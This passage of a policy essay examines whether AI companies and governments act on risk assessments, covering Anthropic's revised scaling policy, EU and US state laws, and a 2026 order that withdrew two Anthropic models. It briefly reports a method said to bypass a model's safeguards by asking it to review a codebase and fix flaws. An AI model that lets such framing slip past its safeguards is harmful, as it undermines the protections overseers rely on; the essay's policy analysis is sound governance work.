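The duty to reply may not be the main reason agencies comply. Congress asked for or required 96% of GAO's work in 2025, and it also controls the agencies' budgets. In May 2024 GAO reported that the Navy had started building a new class of frigate before finishing the design. The following March, Congress gave the programme about $1 billion less than requested, the cost of one ship. Officials who expect such consequences have good reason to answer GAO properly. Britain's Climate Change Committee also has a right to a reply. But nobody has compared similar bodies with and without that right,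 so it's hard to say how much the duty adds.

### Anthropic's fixed commitments

No law obliges an AI company to respond to METR, but a company can bind itself through the thresholds in its safety framework. This is attractive because managers decide what to do before they know how much the company would lose by doing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known such framework. In early versions, Anthropic said, roughly, that it would not continue developing or releasing models above a given level of capability until it had strong enough safeguards.

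The policy had a real effect in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, says the company became better at blocking such misuse than it would have been without something very like the policy. Blocking it required work from many teams with other priorities, and the policy made clear to all of them that the company's leaders wanted it done. A duty to explain can also affect a company's decisions, even when the company imposes it on itself. Anthropic published a report explaining its protections, and when staff proposed weakening one, colleagues would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

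The next thresholds were much more demanding. People understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its models from theft by government-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protections in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

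In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If a model crosses a major threshold | Anthropic pauses unless its safeguards are ready | No automatic pause |
| The strongest safeguards | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic recommends them for the whole industry |
| Anthropic's own safety work | Follows from the thresholds | Follows a published roadmap, which it can change |
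| Risk assessment | Shows that the company has met a standard | Describes the level of risk, every three to six months |

### Why Anthropic changed the policy, and what critics said

Karnofsky's most important argument is that the thresholds were distorting the assessments. Everyone knew that declaring a model over a threshold could do Anthropic great damage, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects people to be more honest in a report that doesn't automatically trigger anything.

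He also argues that a company that paused alone would achieve little. A company may spend a long time unable to show that a risk is low or to convince outsiders that it is high. Anthropic was still in this position over biological weapons nine months after turning on its protections, despite running a large randomized trial. If it paused then, he thinks, competitors would carry on and much of the public would think it was raising a false alarm. He adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, which from the start included language about what it might do if other companies didn't make similar commitments.

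The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues against the new version of the policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects most to the lack of any check that a model must pass before release. The new policy often requires a "strong argument" that the risk is low instead of naming specific safeguards, as the old one did, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. Anthropic can also change the policy whenever it likes. He thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions by adopting the new version. He repeats another critic's point that if a company can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would force it to pause, its attempt to govern itself has failed.

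The critics are right that the old policy did not last until its most demanding commitment had to be met. Karnofsky largely agrees, since he doesn't believe any leading AI company would pause for long just because of a voluntary policy. He is also right that harsh consequences can distort a measurement. Suppose pausing would prevent 50 units of harm for each dangerous model, and milder precautions would prevent 15. If staff admit that a dangerous model has crossed the line only 20% of the time when the result is a pause, but 80% of the time when the result is milder precautions, the strict policy prevents an average of 10 units and the lenient one prevents 12.

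This argument depends on the company judging its own models. If an outside evaluator with no stake in the launch made the decision and spotted 80% of the dangerous models, the strict policy would prevent 40 units. Anthropic could have kept the automatic pause and had somebody else measure the risk. Instead, it removed the pause and invited more outside review. Karnofsky would probably reply that a pause by one company is a bad idea no matter who measures the risk.

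Later events fit both accounts. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, nine months after it had dropped the automatic pause. Karnofsky could say that the change made it easier for the company to be candid, and his critics could say that crossing the threshold now had few consequences. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes follow its own standards even when doing so sets it back. But OpenAI released a successor within about two months. Companies seem able to keep self-set rules through a delay of that length, but there is no example of one doing so through a delay of years.

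### Laws on publishing and laws on acting

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary practices into law. Most of the new duties require companies to publish or report something, but few require them to act on what they find.

| Law | Who assesses the risk | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The company, usually with outside evaluators | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
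| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The company | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU comes closest to requiring action. Companies that sign its code of practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. They also agree to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

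The act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, and require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. An alert therefore reaches people who can act on it, which few outside assessments of AI do. But the Commission doesn't have to investigate or use its other powers after an alert, and it has no equivalent of the American transport secretary's duty to accept a recommendation or publish reasons for refusing.

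California mostly requires disclosure, but it can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, which makes a once-voluntary promise enforceable. The company still decides what to promise, and can change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. This could easily encourage companies to promise less. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic was trying to avoid breaking the California and New York laws when it called the items in its roadmap "public goals" instead of commitments.

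The American fines are also small for the companies concerned. California's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of yearly revenue is about 11 days' worth. A million-dollar fine may be a weaker penalty than embarrassment. It might persuade a company to file a report on time, but it would hardly persuade one to cancel a major release.

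Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors examine, because a company with a vague framework will easily pass an audit that only checks whether it followed that framework.

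The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to override state AI rules that his administration considers burdensome, or to penalise the states that have them. The law firm DWT (2025) expected the states to challenge any concrete steps to carry it out.

### The order that withdrew two models

The US government showed that it could act much faster than any of these laws. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains that the order directed national security agencies to build a secret test of models' hacking abilities, which would help decide which models the system covered.

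Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to such models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut down both models for everyone.

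The evidence behind the order seems to have been a single finding about Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, someone had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known weaknesses, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

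The government apparently learned of the concern from a company, Amazon. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who had raised security concerns about the models that week (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that a phone call from Jassy set off the crackdown.

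Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations worked with Anthropic's staff to test Fable's safeguards, spending thousands of hours in total. None of them found a method that broadly defeated the safeguards, but their work didn't prevent the order. A call from the head of one of the world's largest companies seems to have influenced the decision more than weeks of organised testing did.

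This account comes largely from Anthropic, and the administration disputes part of it. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the problem was Anthropic's response to the reported weakness, which had damaged the government's trust. Officials may also have had secret evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the motive may instead have been the administration's nearly year-long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The public evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

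The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The department may have found that the danger was smaller than it had thought, or Anthropic may have satisfied it in some other way. Either way, the order clearly affected what the company did. But the order is weaker evidence that good assessments influence decisions, because the finding that apparently prompted it was narrow and impossible for outsiders to check.

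On 26 June, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI confirmed it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the company did so under pressure from the administration. In early August the government reportedly completed its voluntary system but kept the contents secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the arrangement as voluntary in name only. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

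Secrecy makes the system less useful to outside assessors. An evaluator can't design a test for a threshold it doesn't know, and a company can't tell which result would delay its launch. There may be good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but the government could still publish who decides, how quickly they must decide and what a company can do if it disagrees.

### Amodei's proposed law

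Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive set out a fuller plan that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He opposes a general pause but proposes that the law should require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

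The plan's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would give assessors time, before the company made its decision, for something close to METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic rather than a ten-day evaluation before release. The plan would also give the findings to somebody with the power to stop the work, and Anthropic's own policy no longer does this automatically.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*), meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. This worry is reasonable for testing requirements, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mainly affect companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

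A month earlier, safety advocates had made the opposite complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. They considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). The draft would have let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

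The court standard would leave out many of the cases that worry assessors. METR's strongest public finding about Anthropic was that the company had "plausibly" crossed a threshold, and METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. No judge would treat that finding as proof of imminent disaster. According to Karnofsky, companies may spend a long time unable to prove either that a risk is low or that it is high. During that time, they could continue if the government had to prove danger, but might have to stop if they had to prove safety. The burden of proof could therefore matter more than the quality of the tests.

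Giving the government more power is also risky, and the June order shows how an administration might use that power. A legal process with published reasons and a right of appeal would make arbitrary decisions less likely. It would also be slower, which is a serious drawback if a model is dangerous.

### How binding rules can spoil assessments

A duty to respond can become a formality. Some of the American officials interviewed about crowd forecasts expected this if analysts had to mention the forecasts in every report. Karnofsky similarly worries that staff who find a safety rule unreasonable may follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. The NTSB partly addresses this problem by judging the content of each reply, so an agency can answer within 90 days and still have its response publicly rated unacceptable. But 197 recommendations had unacceptable responses at the end of 2025, so a bad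 rating often fails to change what an agency does.

Thresholds can also narrow what people look for. Anthropic's old policy put great weight on preventing the theft of its models, so the company worked hard to limit how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this may have led it to neglect duller security improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Mowshowitz points out that Version 3 of the policy has no threshold for hacking, yet four months later the government was worried about hacking. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards against hacking anyway, but a less careful company might test only for the dangers on its list.

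The most serious risk is that companies will avoid tests whose results could bind them. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of triggering a delay that would cost a company 200 units. The test then costs the company 20 units on average, so if it expects the result to be worth less than that, it is better off not running the test. If it does run the test, it has a reason to choose an easy version or to stop once it gets a reassuring answer. California's law does little to prevent this, because it doesn't require outside evaluation. A rule that requires the test and lets someone else choose how to run it would remove most of the temptation, but it would also give the company more reason to argue about where the threshold should be.
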